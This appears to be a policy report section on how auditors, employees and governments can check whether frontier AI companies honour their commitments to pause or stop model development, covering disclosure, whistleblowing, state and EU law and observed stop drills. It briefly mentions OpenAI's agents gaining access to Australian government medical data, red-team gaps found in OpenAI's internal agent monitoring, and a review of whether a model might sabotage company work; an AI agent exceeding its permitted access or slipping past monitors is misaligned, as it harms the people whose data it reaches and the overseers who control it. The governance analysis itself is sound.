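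A real stop that sets the company back badly would be far more informative than a passed drill. If willing leaders would order such a stop 80 percent of the time and unwilling ones 10 percent, seeing it once would raise an observer's confidence that the leaders are willing from 50 to 89 percent. Passing 59 drills in a row would be good evidence that a company's staff can stop a training run within the hour, but it would not show whether the chief executive would give the order while a rival was two weeks from taking the lead.

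## Checks by auditors, staff and governments

Almost everything outsiders know about how a stop clause works comes from the company that wrote it. A company that evaluates its own drills can also choose not to disclose the ones it fails. Auditors, employees and governments can independently check some of what the company reports, but their findings depend heavily on how much access they have.

### What each kind of access reveals

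| Access | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | The wording, the revisions, and whether promised reports came out | Whether anyone followed the text |
| Unredacted reports and written answers | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence | Anything the company left out or didn't know |
| Minutes, messages and interviews | Who decided, when and why | Whether the controls work |
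| Live systems | Whether filters, logs and shutdowns work | What executives would do with billions of dollars at stake |

Outside groups can sometimes check whether a company has kept its commitments using only public documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

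Other failures are visible only to someone who can use the systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them had weak screening. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

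These filters were among the safeguards that had allowed Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 on schedule. The policy then in force required Anthropic to add interim protections or withdraw a model if the required safeguards were missing. That condition was arguably met on the contractor platforms for eleven months, but nobody acted because the gap hadn't been noticed. Even an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report wouldn't have revealed it, because the staff who wrote the report hadn't considered the platforms. A reviewer with a contractor's login could probably have found the gap in minutes by sending a few requests that the filters should have blocked.

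Outside testers have examined internal controls in this way before. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that testers with deep access found several gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

### Following the steps and getting the answer right

Anthropic commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the main procedural promises in its policy. The reviewer checks whether staff followed the steps, but doesn't assess "substantive outcomes", such as whether a model was below a threshold. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings, and none appear to be public. The closest public equivalent is a list of four shortfalls that Anthropic compiled itself in 2024.

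A company can pass a procedural review and still be badly wrong. When Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research, staff ran a survey, wrote a report and had it approved, so a procedural reviewer might have found little to criticise. But METR (2026) reviewed the substance, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on that report alone.

Procedural checks are still valuable for a stop clause because many of its possible failures leave records. A reviewer can see from logs and minutes whether someone recorded a finding, whether a paused run restarted early, and who approved each exception. The reviewer would also apply the clause as written, which companies may be reluctant to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the company would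 change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to be cautious about an obviously risky model even if it technically stayed below a threshold. A reviewer checking procedure would catch the company that ignored a crossing, but would give no credit for caution the rules didn't require.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, analyse how outsiders could check whether a company follows its safety framework. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warn about leaks, costs and damage to reputations. For each practical choice, such as who does the review and how much the company discloses, they set out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options. These options are useful, but the paper doesn't show that reviews change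 what companies do.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Auditors could check an AI company's records of a pause or halt at least as easily as a chimney's emissions, though the company's judgement about a threshold would be harder to check.

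### Outside reviews of Risk Reports

Anthropic's external reviews cover substance, but a full review is compulsory only if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that the redactions are significant. The trust must approve the reviewers and can also request a review of any report, though the result may stay private.

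Under the independence rules, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have relatives or partners there. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish criticism of the company's conduct.

The timing of the review is much weaker. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A review on this schedule can embarrass Anthropic over a decision to proceed, but it will usually come too late to prevent one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust see the report, and may eventually require this.

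When the August 2026 report came out, the trust had not used its power to request a review, and Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time. Anthropic had nevertheless given METR unusual access several times. In a pilot, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave METR five passages left out of the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) thought that report mostly presented its evidence clearly but objected to its reasoning in several places.

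An outsider can get deep access and still disagree in public. But METR's objections to the automated-research argument for Opus 4.6 appeared on 8 May, about three months after the model's release.

The compulsory review may soon face its first test, because Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. The company told investors in November that it had met the automated-research threshold, but it based this claim partly on models it expected to build. It could therefore argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold and that the rule doesn't yet apply.

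Anthropic also had an AI review its draft August report. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the report misrepresented or omitted anything. The check took 24 minutes. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted all of an especially informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. An AI can search far more records than a human auditor, but a review by a model that Anthropic trained is weak independent evidence. A review by a competitor's model, run on Anthropic's computers to prevent leaks, would be more convincing.

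### Employees who speak up

If someone secretly restarts a paused training run, an engineer will probably notice long before an auditor does. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously to more than one recipient, and promises to protect them from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports. Its non-disparagement agreements can't prevent current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

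These arrangements have improved. In December 2025, complaints went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). At least one recipient of a complaint about the officer must now be a director. The scaling policy contains no similar commitment for complaints about the chief executive, the person most able to override a stop. Still, Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, after OpenAI, and AIWI counted four of six that had published none.

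Reporting a problem inside the company can be risky. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different populations. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. The true ratio could be quite different, but it is plausible that reporting internally first raises the risk, because an employer can't punish someone it hasn't identified.

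OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

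Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the information and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. Either way, colleagues who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to say less. A company could make them less afraid to speak by listing in advance what staff may tell a reviewer and promising not to discipline anyone who keeps to it.

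California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations of the law or substantial dangers to public safety to the state's attorney general or to federal regulators, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happened to see a paused run restart might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also might not protect an employee who told METR instead, because METR is an outside evaluator, not a regulator.

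### If a company ignored its own stop clause

A legal duty to follow a framework would matter most if a stop condition was met and executives carried on anyway. Three sets of rules are relevant to that situation.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if it has signed the code |
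| What if it changes the framework? | It publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Much the same | It gives the EU's AI Office the new text and the reasons, and publishes a summary where necessary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Could a regulator act? | It could sue for a fine | It could seek a fine, and could write more detailed rules beforehand | It could impose a fine and have the model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |

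SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (statute text reproduced by Counsel Stack). If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and explain the change within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical level may not be enforceable under SB 53, because it isn't in the framework the company designated under that law. Anthropic's promises to delay may not be enforceable either, because the company covers its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance framework. The attorney general would first have to show that the right document contained the promise, and then that the company had broken it. If the wording were as loose as "sufficiently minimize",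 a company could often defend continuing development.

The attorney general would also have to find out that a developer had ignored a stop clause. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ignoring a stop clause isn't in itself such an incident. Independent audits might have made violations easier to discover, but the legislature dropped a requirement for them while amending the bill. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

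A $1 million fine is trivial for these companies. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. Lawyers could argue that each day of continued training was a separate violation, but even 100 fines would total less than a day of Anthropic's revenue. Executives would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself, which would bring publicity and demands for internal documents.

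California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

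The state also called OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A nuisance claim is potentially stronger than SB 53 because a court can order a defendant to end the nuisance. But the state sued about four months after the breach, and a company that ignored a six-week pause would have finished training long before such a case began. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

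New York's law is similar. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but New York lowered them before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is a new state office that can write rules, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If its powers allow it, the office could require companies to name who orders a stop, or to report when a stop condition is met. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

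The California and New York laws both define a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but stop clauses depend on what a model can do. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer operations than that.

The European rules are the strongest of the three. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. However, the company first decides whether the risk is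 acceptable, and the Commission has the most power over models on the European market. It would be much harder for the Commission to regulate a model that a company used only inside its American offices.

### Proposals in Washington

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

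A power like this would rarely help to enforce a stop clause. A good clause takes effect before danger is imminent, and the trigger may be that the company can't show a model is safe. The government would have to prove that the model is dangerous, with less access to the evidence than the company has. It could act in an obvious emergency but would struggle to stop a model that hasn't been shown to be either safe or dangerous.

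Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes closer supervision in an August 2026 blueprint. *The Frontier Scenario*, the group's fictional account of how the blueprint might work, is set at a company called Unicorn AI. In the story, ten to twelve federal examiners work inside the company permanently, as bank supervisors do at banks. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a separate federal team has 30 days to test a version without safeguards. Unicorn's own tests had placed the model's hacking ability just below a threshold, but the federal team finds that it exceeds the threshold. Unicorn then has seven days to submit a plan for fixing the problem, and internal use stops in the meantime because Unicorn's own framework requires it.

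This would deal with two of the worst weaknesses of a stop clause, since the company would no longer be the only judge of its model and couldn't quietly rewrite its rules. But Unicorn cooperates readily, so the scenario barely tests the system. The public would also never hear of the dispute. The proposed tests cover finished models, so a clause requiring a pause in training would depend on the resident examiners noticing a breach.

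### Who should hold the decision

Jackson argues that it is negligent to let any private company decide whether its own model is safe to release. OpenAI may have been right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a financial reason to release it, and its competitors may choose differently. OpenAI's agents also gained access to Australian government medical data, and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Anthropic's policy gives Jackson's view some support, since it suggests that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best judges of whether an argument for safety is adequate.

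One argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they know more and can act faster. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra after a few days of alarming tests, whereas the examiners in the Unicorn scenario have a month. Governments can also make poor decisions. The June 2026 order to withdraw Fable 5, for example, had no clear release condition. An administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked or spare one it favoured. And if only the government could order a stop, executives might treat the absence of an order as permission to carry on.

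A stop needs to begin quickly, and the company is nearly always the first to know that something is wrong. Independence matters more in deciding when to end the stop, because by then the company has been losing money for weeks and wants to believe that the problem is solved. A sensible division would let either the company or the government begin a stop, but require an outside body to agree that the release condition has been met. That body would need a deadline and would have to give written reasons, so that it couldn't keep a safe model off the market by doing nothing.

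### What an observed stop test would need

None of these checks shows in advance whether a company can carry out a stop. An outsider could learn much about this by watching a drill. No developer appears to have held a drill with an observer who published the result, but such a drill would need few new arrangements.

| Element | Minimum requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Observers | One person who can read computer logs and one who knows the framework, both paid from a fund that the company doesn't control |
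| Standard | Pass marks that the company gives the observers before the test |
| Access to people | A seat in the room where executives decide, and private interviews afterwards |
| Access to systems | Read-only logs of jobs, checkpoints and permissions, and the right to submit a harmless job that the stop should block |
| Confidentiality | Observers read sensitive material on company machines and keep trade secrets, but the agreement doesn't cover the grade |
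| Result | A published pass or fail for each step, on a date fixed in advance |

The observers wouldn't need the model's weights, its training methods or any information about weapons. They should choose the date themselves, within a window of perhaps two months, so that the company can't prepare for a known date. Staff would need written permission to answer the observers' questions, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

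Publishing a separate grade for each step matters because a single grade could hide the weakest step. For example, engineers might stop a training run in 20 minutes after executives had put off ordering it for three days. The company could keep the details of a fault private until the fault was fixed, but it would still have to disclose the failure.

A company would also have to announce each test before it took place. Otherwise it could run several and publish only the successes. If it had an even chance of passing each test, it would have a 94 percent chance of passing at least one of four secret tests. A publicly traded company would need to release the result to everyone at once, and observers couldn't trade its shares.

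Company lawyers would probably object that publishing a failed drill exposes the company to lawsuits. Regulators could respond by stating that a failed drill is not itself a violation, as long as the company fixes the fault and repeats the drill by a set date. New York's new office might be able to do this through its rules, and could then require the drills.
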